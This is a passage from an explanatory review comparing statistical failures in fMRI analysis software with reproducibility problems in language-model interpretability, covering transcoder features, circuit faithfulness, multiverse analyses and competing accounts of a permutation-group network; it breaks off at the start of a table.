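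### Strict thresholds and default settings

In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) defended the method behind SPM. Its formulas for cluster size are approximations that hold only at high thresholds, so they considered the failure at a threshold of 0.01 well known and consistent with the theory. When they compared two groups of ten people at a threshold of 0.001, the error rates were acceptable.

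They also argued that some of the apparent false positives were real signals. Eklund and colleagues had used the same invented timing for everyone in a group, so if everyone's signal drifted in the same way at the start of a scan, the drift could match that timing, and the software would be right to detect it. Such drift could affect tests of whether a single group's activity differs from zero, but it would cancel out when two groups were compared.

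Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, pointed out that Flandin and Friston had also changed the voxel size. Before a group analysis, the software fits each scan to a standard brain and redraws it on a new grid of voxels. Eklund and colleagues used 2 mm voxels, the default in SPM and FSL, while Flandin and Friston used 3 mm voxels. Mueller and colleagues analysed 47 resting scans at several voxel sizes and found that smaller voxels consistently gave lower corrected p-values. Redrawing a scan on a finer grid adds no information about the brain, yet a researcher could make a result significant just by choosing smaller voxels.

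In their 2018 reply, Eklund and colleagues tested new timings with two pretend tasks and longer rests, including a version in which each person had a different random timing. Error rates did not fall, which counts against the idea that the shared timing caused the inflation. But the critics were partly right that resting scans contain real signals. In scans from one site, in Oulu, clusters appeared near a large vein at the top of the brain, and even the permutation test gave too many false positives for single groups. The test reached the intended rate only after they cleaned the scans with software retrained for that site and tested for both increases and decreases.

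By then the two sides agreed that 0.01 was unsafe and 0.001 much better. They still disagreed about whether 0.001 was good enough. For most users, though, the choice of program probably mattered more than this debate. Nichols published counts from 480 papers that reported their threshold, and they follow the programs' default settings closely:

| Program | Default threshold | Papers | Share that used 0.01 or looser |
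|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 | 298 | 9% |
| FSL | 0.01 | 68 | 78% |
| AFNI | none | 57 | 32% |

The formulas fail at low thresholds. A specialist could know this, but an FSL user who kept the default settings would still use a low threshold. Flandin and Friston mention new researchers who enter the field unfamiliar with these issues.

### Ten teams with one tool

When several teams report the same finding, readers treat their agreement as evidence. That evidence is weaker if the teams could all have made the same mistake. Suppose each of ten teams has a 5% chance of reaching a particular false conclusion. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reach it is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But if the error comes from a tool they all use, which has a 5% chance of being wrong on this question, the chance that all ten reach the false conclusion is 5%.

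Real teams can make both kinds of error. Let s be the chance that the tool leads everyone to the false conclusion, and e the chance that a team gets there through its own mistake. Then

chance that all n teams are wrong = s + (1 − s)eⁿ

Extra teams shrink only the second term. With s and e both at 5%, the results are:

| Teams that agree | All use the same tool | Each uses a different tool |
|---|---|---|
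| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 5.0% | less than one in ten billion |

A result found by two teams with different tools is therefore more convincing than one found by ten teams with the same tool. But different tools can share a mistake. SPM, FSL and AFNI were separate programs, but a researcher who checked an SPM result in FSL would have relied on the Gaussian curve both times.

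The fault in the cluster tests was relatively mild. It produced false clusters from noise, which differs from one group of people to the next, so a second team would seldom have found the same false cluster. New participants could therefore expose many of the errors even if the second team used the same software. The false clusters were not spread quite evenly, however, and appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, near the middle of the brain.

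Nichols recommends combining many such studies to see which effects hold up, but the software for combining them can also have faults. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* mentions errors in GingerALE, a program for this kind of meta-analysis, that inflated false positives until version 2.3.6 came out in 2016.

Rerunning a language model adds no new noise, so repeating a trace repeats any fault in the transcoder. Even ten users who each write their own prompt will be looking at the same set of features.

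### Features that depend on the training run

Transcoder training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same model can produce different features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) counted how many features in transcoders of five sizes had a close match in a transcoder from another run. About 9,800 of the 32,000 features in the smallest size had a match, compared with only 22,000 of the million in the largest. Those 22,000 accounted for 14% of all feature activations.

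Most of the repeated features in the smallest transcoder were copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if it reads from and writes to almost the same directions as one neuron in the original MLP layer. About 94% of the neuron features in that transcoder had a match in the other run, compared with about 9% of the other features. These other features also fitted the original model less well in a second test, which compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small input changes.

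These less stable features can still describe something real in the text. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. For each phrase, they took the best candidate and inspected the passage that activated it most. That passage contained the phrase in 76% of cases when the candidates were transcoder features, and in almost none when they were neurons. It remains doubtful whether the model uses these features in its computation.

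If ten users of one downloaded transcoder report a feature for legal threats, they have all found the same entry in the same file. Another training run might have divided the concept among several features or combined it with something else. A user can check whether the finding depends on that transcoder by repeating the analysis with one from a different run, if available, or with the model's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from neurons and found that many of the nodes matched those in the transcoder graphs. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes for all but one of the transcoders they tested. Neuron features were much less common in the early layers, so a comparison with neurons would confirm less of the graph there.

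### Addition as a helix or a lookup table

Some biases come from the training method itself and would reappear in every run. Addition is the clearest example. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number a follow a helix. One part grows in a straight line with a, and the others go round circles:

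cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

On the circle with T = 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°, so numbers with the same last digit share a position. A model can then add numbers by adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the 6 is at 216° and the 9 is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. Their sum, 342°, is the position of 95. Researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm.

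Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then replaced the activations for that number with the helix's prediction for the original number. This raised the model's score for the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they restored the full original activations. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by 3.1, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. The helix is probably not the model's only representation of numbers, because it did less well than a general-purpose summary of the activations on three other tasks, including integer division.

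In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover the helix and instead contain "lookup table features" for different combinations of inputs. One example is the feature in Haiku that responds to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. They say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because training rewards them for preserving information but not for preserving its arrangement.

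The training formula for a basic SAE shows how this can happen, because it includes a penalty of λ times the total strength of the active features. Suppose the activations are ten points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, one for each last digit, and all the features have length 1. Two sets of features can reproduce the points perfectly:

- **One feature per digit.** A single feature is active at strength 1, so the penalty is λ.
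- **Four features pointing up, down, left and right.** For a point at angle θ, the total strength is |cos θ| + |sin θ|. The average over the ten points is 1.26, so the penalty is 1.26λ.

The four directions keep the circle visible, but training favours the ten separate features because they give a lower loss. A transcoder that limits the number of active features has a similar bias, since representing a point takes one of the ten features but usually two of the four directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) concludes that in practice SAEs cover curved structures with many local, partly redundant features. The group as a whole preserves the shape, but a person who reads the features one at a time will not see it.

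The lookup table may still be partly right. The graphs and the helix come partly from different models, and Haiku may not add in the same way as GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues, whom Kantamneni and Tegmark cite, studied the same three models and attributed their arithmetic to rules of thumb in specific neurons. Both accounts can be true, because Kantamneni and Tegmark were also able to describe the inputs to individual neurons with helices. A neuron that seems to follow a narrow rule may be responding to one part of the circle.

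The stronger claim, that a model adds by memorising a table of digit pairs, may be wrong. Ten users could trace ten different sums, find lookup features every time and take this as confirmation. A newly trained transcoder would probably show them too. Finding the helix requires comparing the activations for many numbers at once, which a graph of one prompt does not do.

### Gaps that every user inherits

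Users who share transcoders also share their gaps, which appear in the graphs as error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues report that many graphs contain too many of these nodes to trace the important circuits. They measure this with a replacement score, the share of the influence in a graph that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. One set of transcoders for GPT-2 scored 0.72, so about 28% of the influence came from error nodes. When they trained these transcoders further to imitate GPT-2's predictions, the predictions improved but the score fell slightly, to 0.71. If a mechanism lies in one of these gaps, a hundred users who fail to find it provide little more evidence that it does not exist than one user does.

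The type of transcoder can also bias how many reasoning steps users count. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic. The first release of circuit-tracer supported only per-layer transcoders, the type that produced the long chain of Copenhagen features, so early users who counted the steps in a model's reasoning could all have overcounted in the same way. Users of cross-layer transcoders could instead undercount, because the resulting graphs can merge steps that the original model takes separately.

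Few users are likely to train their own cross-layer transcoders. Each feature needs a separate set of output weights for its own layer and every later one. In a 12-layer model, that makes 78 sets, compared with 12 for per-layer transcoders. Storing a one-billion-parameter Llama model's activations from every layer for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. Lindsey and colleagues describe ways to avoid storing them all, but downloading a finished transcoder is far easier.

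The general-purpose code that these tools rely on can contain bugs. While training transcoders, the same researchers used a function in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, that quickly finds most of the largest values in a list. The user sets the share of the largest values it should find on average. The researchers found that a formula behind the function was wrong, which made it slightly more accurate than requested and slightly slower. A mistake in the other direction would have dropped more active features than the user intended, without an error message.

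Separate implementations are a good defence against such bugs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its own library for attribution graphs, and Goodfire wrote another for internal use. Lindsey and colleagues report that the new versions reproduced many of the original findings, so a coding error in one program is unlikely to explain them. But all these programs build their graphs from transcoders, so their agreement cannot show whether transcoders divide the model's computation correctly.

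## One question analysed in many defensible ways

Users who share a tool can all make the same mistake, but they can also disagree. Most analysis software leaves many settings to the user, and an expert would often accept several options for each. Statisticians call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. In a multiverse analysis, a researcher measures their effect by running every defensible combination on the same data and reporting how far the results agree.

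### 6,912 ways to analyse one experiment

A pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw scans into a map of brain activity. Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, built thousands of pipelines for one published experiment. In the experiment, thirteen people had to respond to a cue but hold back if a stop signal appeared. Carp compared their brain activity when they held back and when they responded.

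Carp picked ten steps, such as correcting for head movement and blurring the images to reduce noise. Published studies differed in how they carried out each step, and Carp included between two and four options for each:

2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 6,912 pipelines

Five methods of correcting for multiple tests then gave 34,560 maps. About 90% of the brain's voxels were significantly active in at least one map, but no voxel was active in all of them. The strictest correction typically marked 0.16% of the brain as active and the loosest marked 12.8%, although researchers often describe either one as correcting for multiple comparisons. Carp concluded that a persistent researcher could find activity almost anywhere in the brain, and could also make it disappear from any chosen region.

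Some results were much more stable. One spot in the right temporal lobe was active in 93% of the maps, and another, in a frontal region that neuroscientists associate with self-control, was active in 77%. Carp judged that the original study's conclusions largely held up. The exact location of peak activity was less certain, and in the left hemisphere it fell in 672 different places across the maps. A claim that a region takes part in a task is therefore safer than a claim about exactly where the activity peaks.

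This variation adds false findings only if researchers report their results selectively. Carp knew of no direct evidence that fMRI researchers did this, but surveys had found similar behaviour in clinical trials. Researchers can also do it without intending to mislead, for example by adjusting the settings until a new result agrees with earlier studies.

### Seventy teams and nine hypotheses

Carp counted every pipeline equally, but researchers use some far more often than others. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) measured how much results vary when researchers choose their own pipelines. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles with an equal chance of winning one sum or losing another. The possible losses were half the size of the possible gains in group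 A and came from the same range as the gains in group B.

The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses with their usual methods and answer yes or no to each. No two teams used the same pipeline. The last column of the table is calculated from the number of teams that gave each answer.

| Hypothesis | Teams that answered yes | Pairs of teams that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with gains (A) | 37% | 47% |
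| 2. The same in group B | 21% | 34% |
| 3. Activity in the ventral striatum rises with gains (A) | 23% | 36% |
| 4. The same in group B | 33% | 45% |
| 5. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex falls with losses (A) | 84% | 27% |
| 6. The same in group B | 33% | 45% |
| 7. Activity in the amygdala rises with losses (A) | 6% | 11% |
| 8. The same in group B | 6% | 11% |
| 9. The amygdala responds more to losses in B than in A | 6% | 11% |

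On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority (50% would be an even split). Two teams chosen at random would disagree about 30% of the time.

Each hypothesis had support from at least four teams, which leaves plenty of room for selective reporting. Even on one of hypotheses 7 to 9, a researcher who tried up to ten of the 70 pipelines at random, stopping at the first positive result, would have about a 47% chance of finding one.

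The teams' evidence was more alike than their answers. Each team mapped the strength of the evidence at every voxel before applying a threshold. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had similar maps, with average correlations between 0.44 and 0.85, but teams within that group still gave different answers. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues then applied the same threshold and region boundaries to every team's map, and the answers still varied about as much. A small difference between two maps can put a region above the threshold in one and below it in the other.

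Teams with smoother maps were more likely to answer yes, as were teams that used FSL rather than SPM, though the software result was less robust. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. On hypotheses 1 and 3, seven teams' maps ran opposite to those of the main group, and four of these teams had used a model that didn't separate the effect of a larger gain from the effect of doing the task at all. A multiverse analysis can't be used to distinguish such a mistake from a legitimate choice, because it assumes that every pipeline is correct, as *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes in its own analysis of these maps.

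When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps from all the teams, they found support for hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6. Most teams had answered no to three of these, so a majority vote would have missed effects that the pooled analysis detected. The pooled result still depends on one set of participants, so pooling can't correct for anything unusual about those 108 people.

Researchers also expected far more positive results than the teams reported. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran two prediction markets in which people bet on how many teams had answered yes to each hypothesis. On average, 28% of teams had answered yes. Outsiders predicted 69%, and members of the teams, who knew their own results, predicted 60%. The team members did rank the hypotheses almost exactly in order of how many teams had answered yes.

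Neuroscientists are still working out which analysis choices make results vary most. To help, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) published *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, which provides the results of 24 typical pipelines for 1,080 people.

### The choices behind a circuit

Researchers who look for circuits in language models face similar choices. Their most common test case is indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model receives an unfinished sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

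To find the circuit automatically, software treats attention heads and MLP layers as the nodes of a graph and the connections between them as edges. It estimates how much each edge matters by patching in information from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with three different names. It averages these estimates over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects. The researcher then ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name is left:

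faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit intact) / (preference in the full model) × 100%

The preference is the difference between the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives to "Mary" and "John". If this difference is 4 in the full model and 3 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices researchers make when testing a circuit's faithfulness. They choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole nodes or single edges, what to put in place of the original values, which tokens to include, whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven well-known papers that Miller and colleagues compared had made the same six choices. They also found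 that seemingly insignificant changes could have a large effect on the faithfulness score.

Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. If a researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros, the circuit must work out both that a name comes next and which name it is. If the replacement values come from the same sentence with different names, they still show that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to identify the right one. Both tests are reasonable, but a circuit could pass the second and fail the first. Miller and colleagues therefore ask researchers to be more precise about what they claim a circuit does. When two settings test different claims, their answers can differ and both be right.

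The prompts matter as well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index:

J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one of them)

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, they have 128 distinct edges between them, so J is 72/128, or 0.56. J also averaged 0.56 across circuits found using 100 new samples drawn from the same prompts, with repeats allowed. Rewording the prompts instead gave an average of 0.80, equivalent to sharing 89 edges out of 100.

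One reason a circuit can change with the sample of prompts is that an edge may matter a lot on one prompt and little on the next. In GPT-2 small, where Méloux and colleagues could calculate the effects exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a widely used fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. An edge close to the cut-off can then enter or leave the circuit when the sample changes.

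Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On a task where a Llama model had to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one group of settings produced a circuit with 28 edges and another produced one with 10. The two circuits had three edges in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so this measure gave almost no reason to prefer either.

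The same model's circuits for the indirect-object task also overlapped little, but they had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability is therefore weak evidence about whether good circuits are unstable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if J averages above 0.8 across at least 100 samples. They also caution that unstable results don't prove that several explanations fit equally well, because more data or better approximations might reduce the instability.

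### A multiverse for one circuit

An unstable circuit could still lead to a stable conclusion if the edges that change are unimportant. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this by examining the claim someone might make about each circuit. The study used GPT-2 small, the indirect-object identification task, and only analysis options from published software. Mahale preregistered the analysis plan before the main run.

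A specification is one complete set of choices. The plan had seven methods of scoring edges, 22 combinations of ablation method and corrupted prompt, two versions of the prompts, five random samples of them, four measures of performance and three thresholds for choosing the circuit's size:

7 × 22 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 18,480 specifications

One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, even though the task was the software library's own standard example. Mahale didn't fix the bug, because the study was also a test of the library. The other six methods left 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

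A short program turned each circuit into one of nine possible claims, such as "late layers, sparse". It recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, based on how many components it used. Mahale avoided using a language model for this step because variation in its output would have been mixed up with variation in the circuits.

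Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications chosen at random lead to different claims. If N specifications produce a claim and n of them produce claim c, then

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where the sum covers all the claims. Suppose that ten specifications produce three claims, five of them "early", three "late" and two "middle". Then F is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90, or 69%.

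In the full study, F was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41% of specifications. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", accounted for 28% and placed the same behaviour at the opposite end of the model. Another 642 specifications pointed to the middle layers, so someone who preferred that answer could have chosen one of those.

The flip rate is more than twice the 30% disagreement among the neuroimaging teams, but those teams had only two possible answers. Mahale found a flip rate of 39.5% for a simpler claim with two possible versions. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because Mahale weighted all specifications equally, while the teams used the methods they trusted.

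### How much of the disagreement comes from size

Some circuits had ten edges, while others had 10,000 of the model's 32,491. The table shows how the flip rate changes when Mahale compares only specifications that have something in common.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| The ablation method | 70.1% |
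| The measure of performance | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| The size of the circuit, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

Fixing the size of the circuit removes most of the disagreement, but analysts using these methods don't choose the size directly, because it results from their other choices. Fixing any one of those other choices does not remove most of the disagreement. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt accounted for about 79% of the variation in size, so fixing both might reduce the flip rate much more than fixing either one. Mahale reports results only for fixing one setting at a time.

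Circuit size also explains much of the contradiction between early and late layers. Judging by the counts, all 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the claim "early layers, distributed". Such circuits contain almost a third of the model's edges, so they hardly locate the behaviour. The 27% in the last row is probably the fairest summary of the disagreement about location, and it is still above the 20% threshold that Mahale set in advance.

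The comparison with random circuits also depends on size. Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the real circuits and turned them into claims in the same way. Overall, their flip rate was 67.7%, so the real circuits appeared less stable than random ones. With size fixed, the order reversed, to 27.5% for real circuits and 42.3% for random ones. Results for individual sizes show why:

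| Edges in the circuit | Flip rate, real circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 edges touches every attention head and MLP layer, so it always leads to the same claim, regardless of how the model works. Small circuits provide a better comparison, and the software's results for them were more consistent than chance.

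Two features of the study limit how far its numbers generalize. One of the four performance measures almost always yielded a circuit while the other three usually did not, so that measure produced 52% of the claims. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M with 924 combinations of analysis choices, compared with 1,540 in the original study, not counting the choice of performance measure and threshold. He had not run it by August 2026, and no results seem to have appeared since.

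### Filing a circuit with a regulator

Mahale chose these claims with the EU AI Act in mind. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system". A company might describe a circuit there, but Mahale argues that the description would be useful only if a second competent analyst would reach a compatible one.

The proposed test is simple. The company lists the settings that an analyst could defend, runs them all, and finds the share that supports the commonest claim. It can file the claim if

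share of the commonest claim ≥ 1 − α

where α is the amount of disagreement the regulator will tolerate. Even with α at 20%, the commonest claim would need 80% support, and it had 41%. All six versions of the claims that Mahale tried failed. The closest was the one with two possible answers, at 73%.

A regulator using this test would not have to decide which settings are best, but it would have to judge whether the company's list was long enough, because a company could raise its score by leaving out settings that give a different answer. A vaguer claim would also score higher, and a claim with only one possible version would always pass. A high score wouldn't show that the claim was true, since all the methods on the list could share a bias.

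### Different circuits for the same computation

Different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to complete a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the model should continue with "D". They kept the task the same but used common words in some prompts and rare words in others.

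The models seem to copy common and rare words in similar ways, even though the circuits for them contained different edges. When Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other kinds of words, edges that appeared only in the circuit for one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare words also left the computation working. A researcher who had compared only the circuits' edges might have concluded that the models copy common and rare words in different ways.

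To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules. In these models, the tests showed that the circuits differed in both function and structure. Even with the same kind of words, repeated searches found different edges that did the same job. The researchers suggest that the software returns one of many equivalent circuits each time.

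If the same is true of the indirect-object task, Mahale's flip rate may mostly measure which of many equivalent circuits each specification happened to select. Mahale's reply is that equivalent circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right about 60% of the time, but they could reach nearly that figure just by having similar accuracy. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

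κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

κ is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no higher than expected. The expected agreement was about 59.7% and the observed agreement was 60.3%, which gives a κ of 0.015, so the circuits were not interchangeable by this measure.

This reply is weaker than it looks. Accuracy ranged from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest, and choosing between the two names at random would score 50%. There is little reason to expect two circuits that barely perform the task to succeed on the same prompts. Two circuits with 95% accuracy would agree on about 90% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated, so κ depends on whether their few errors coincide. They might work in the same way on all the other prompts. Mahale's result therefore doesn't show that the model has more than one mechanism, although it does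 show that one circuit can't replace another.

The two studies also used different software. Mahale used edge attribution patching and related methods, which score each edge separately. Makou and colleagues avoided these because they can select edges that don't connect into a working circuit. In their larger models, one such method recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the slower method they chose recovered 79–99% with circuits of the same size. Some of the disagreement Mahale found may therefore come from fast methods that produce poor circuits. That would still matter to users, who are likely to prefer a fast method.

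Makou and colleagues found that the choice of which connections to keep when testing a circuit can also hide the problem. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, including those the search did not select. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections. A user who reported the higher score could present a poor circuit as a nearly complete explanation.

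In other cases, analyses may disagree because the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced the indirect-object task one prompt at a time and found that the circuits fell into distinct groups. In GPT-2 small, the groups depended largely on the order of the names, and attention heads received different information in each. If a model uses one mechanism when John comes first and another when Mary does, an average over both kinds of prompt may describe neither mechanism, and it will change with the proportion of each kind. This probably explains little of Mahale's result, since fixing the version of the prompts reduced the flip rate by less than one percentage point.

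None of these multiverse or stability studies varied the settings of an attribution graph, where the choice of transcoders, the pruning threshold and the grouping of features could all affect the claim. Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of features have the same problem. Features might reduce it by separating functions that share a single attention head or MLP layer, but they also give the user more choices.

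## Several incompatible explanations that fit equally well

When analysts disagree because they used different settings, one of them may have had better settings. A disagreement is harder to settle when two conflicting explanations both fit everything the analysts have measured. In 2023 and 2024, three groups of researchers encountered this problem in a network small enough to test on every possible input.

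### A network that combines shuffles

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same result as one of the 120. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same result as doing both in order. Mathematicians call the 120 shuffles, with this rule for combining them, the group S₅, and call combining two of them multiplication. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which still uses this task, describes it as completing a multiplication table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The network trains on a random 40% of the entries, leaving 8,640 for testing. It first memorises the training entries and only much later learns to fill in the rest.

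The network has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. For two shuffles x and y, it gives each possible answer z the score

score(z) = bias(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) × ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

where the sum covers the neurons. Each neuron adds a number for x to a number for y, and ReLU turns negative totals into zero. The researchers could read every one of these numbers, but they disagreed about what the network was doing with them.

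### Multiplying matrices or tracking cards

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A shuffle of five cards can take the form of a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones, with a 1 on the diagonal for each card that stays in place. Multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. To check a possible answer, the network would multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that answer and add up the diagonal, a sum called the trace. If the answer is right, all five cards return to their places and the trace is 5. If it is wrong, the trace is at most 3. (The network they studied in most detail used a more compact 4 × 4 version, whose trace is always one lower.)

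They had four kinds of evidence:

- Two traces, one from the 4 × 4 matrices and one that only records whether a shuffle is odd or even, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 scores.
- The same two sets of matrices accounted for almost all of the numbers the network stores for its inputs.
- About 11% of the variance in the main group of neurons matched the entries of the product matrix. When Chughtai and colleagues removed this part, the network did worse than random guessing.
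- Removing the parts that their account treated as noise did no harm and often improved the results.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They proposed that each neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a particular set of shuffles called a coset. One such set contains every shuffle that moves the card in position 5 to position 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to position k, and the second moves whatever is in position j to position 1. The card ends up in position 1 only if j and k are equal. In an example they give, the neuron adds 2k − 6 for the first shuffle to 6 − 2j for the second:

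(2k − 6) + (6 − 2j) = 2(k − j)

The total is zero exactly when the card reaches position 1. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the answers that put the card in position 1 are ruled out. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final positions, the network can determine the whole shuffle.

Researchers trained 128 networks on the permutation group S₅ and 100 on S₆. Over 99% of the neurons had activations that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of these neurons, they hardly varied within a coset. In 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, removing the neurons without this pattern left the accuracy unchanged.

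Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrices also fitted cosets. Suppose a wrong answer puts three of the five cards in the right place. Applying the right answer and then undoing the wrong one leaves three cards fixed, so the 5 × 5 trace is 3. The two answers also share three of the 25 cosets. The trace equals the number of shared cosets for every possible answer, so a network that counted shared cosets would give the same scores as one that calculated traces, and the scores alone cannot be used to tell which method a network uses.

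The two groups also disagreed about what they observed. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for the simple calculation of odd and even.

### A third account that includes both patterns

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained another 100 networks on S₅ and found both patterns in all of them. They explained the patterns with a structure that both earlier papers had missed (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024).

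The 4 × 4 matrices act on five evenly spaced vectors, one for each position, and every shuffle rearranges the vectors just as it rearranges the cards. With four cards, the vectors would point to the corners of a tetrahedron. The network assigns each position a number, which is how far its vector extends in a particular direction. A neuron then subtracts one position's number from another's, much as in the calculation with j and k. In a complete circuit, all 25 tests use the same five numbers, so the right answer wins by the same margin for every pair of shuffles.

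A neuron of this kind fits both earlier descriptions. Its numbers are combinations of the matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and they are the same for all shuffles in a coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that any set of numbers with both properties must have this structure, and that neither property alone is enough. They rejected the claim that either paper had fully explained the algorithm, because Chughtai and colleagues hadn't shown how ReLU could multiply matrices and Stander and colleagues hadn't shown why the network learned particular numbers.

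*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two earlier papers as "partially correct but incomparable". "Partially correct" is fair, but Wu and colleagues, who called the earlier accounts incomplete, did compare the two patterns and worked out exactly how they are related.

They also tested the explanations in a new way. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input. For each explanation, they built an ideal network that followed it exactly and calculated the margin by which the right answer would outscore the others. They then calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. For any input where the margin was larger than this difference, the real network had to be right.

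Using their account, Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. Using the coset account, they could not guarantee anything for any network. This supports the new account but is only weak evidence against the coset account, because a cautious step in the calculation can ruin a guarantee even if the account is correct. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. In many of the others, they found departures from their account, such as missing tests.

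### Interventions that both explanations pass

Stander and colleagues had also tested the coset account by changing their networks in several ways, and the results matched it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where counting restarts at 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks.

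| Change to the network | Accuracy, shuffles | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
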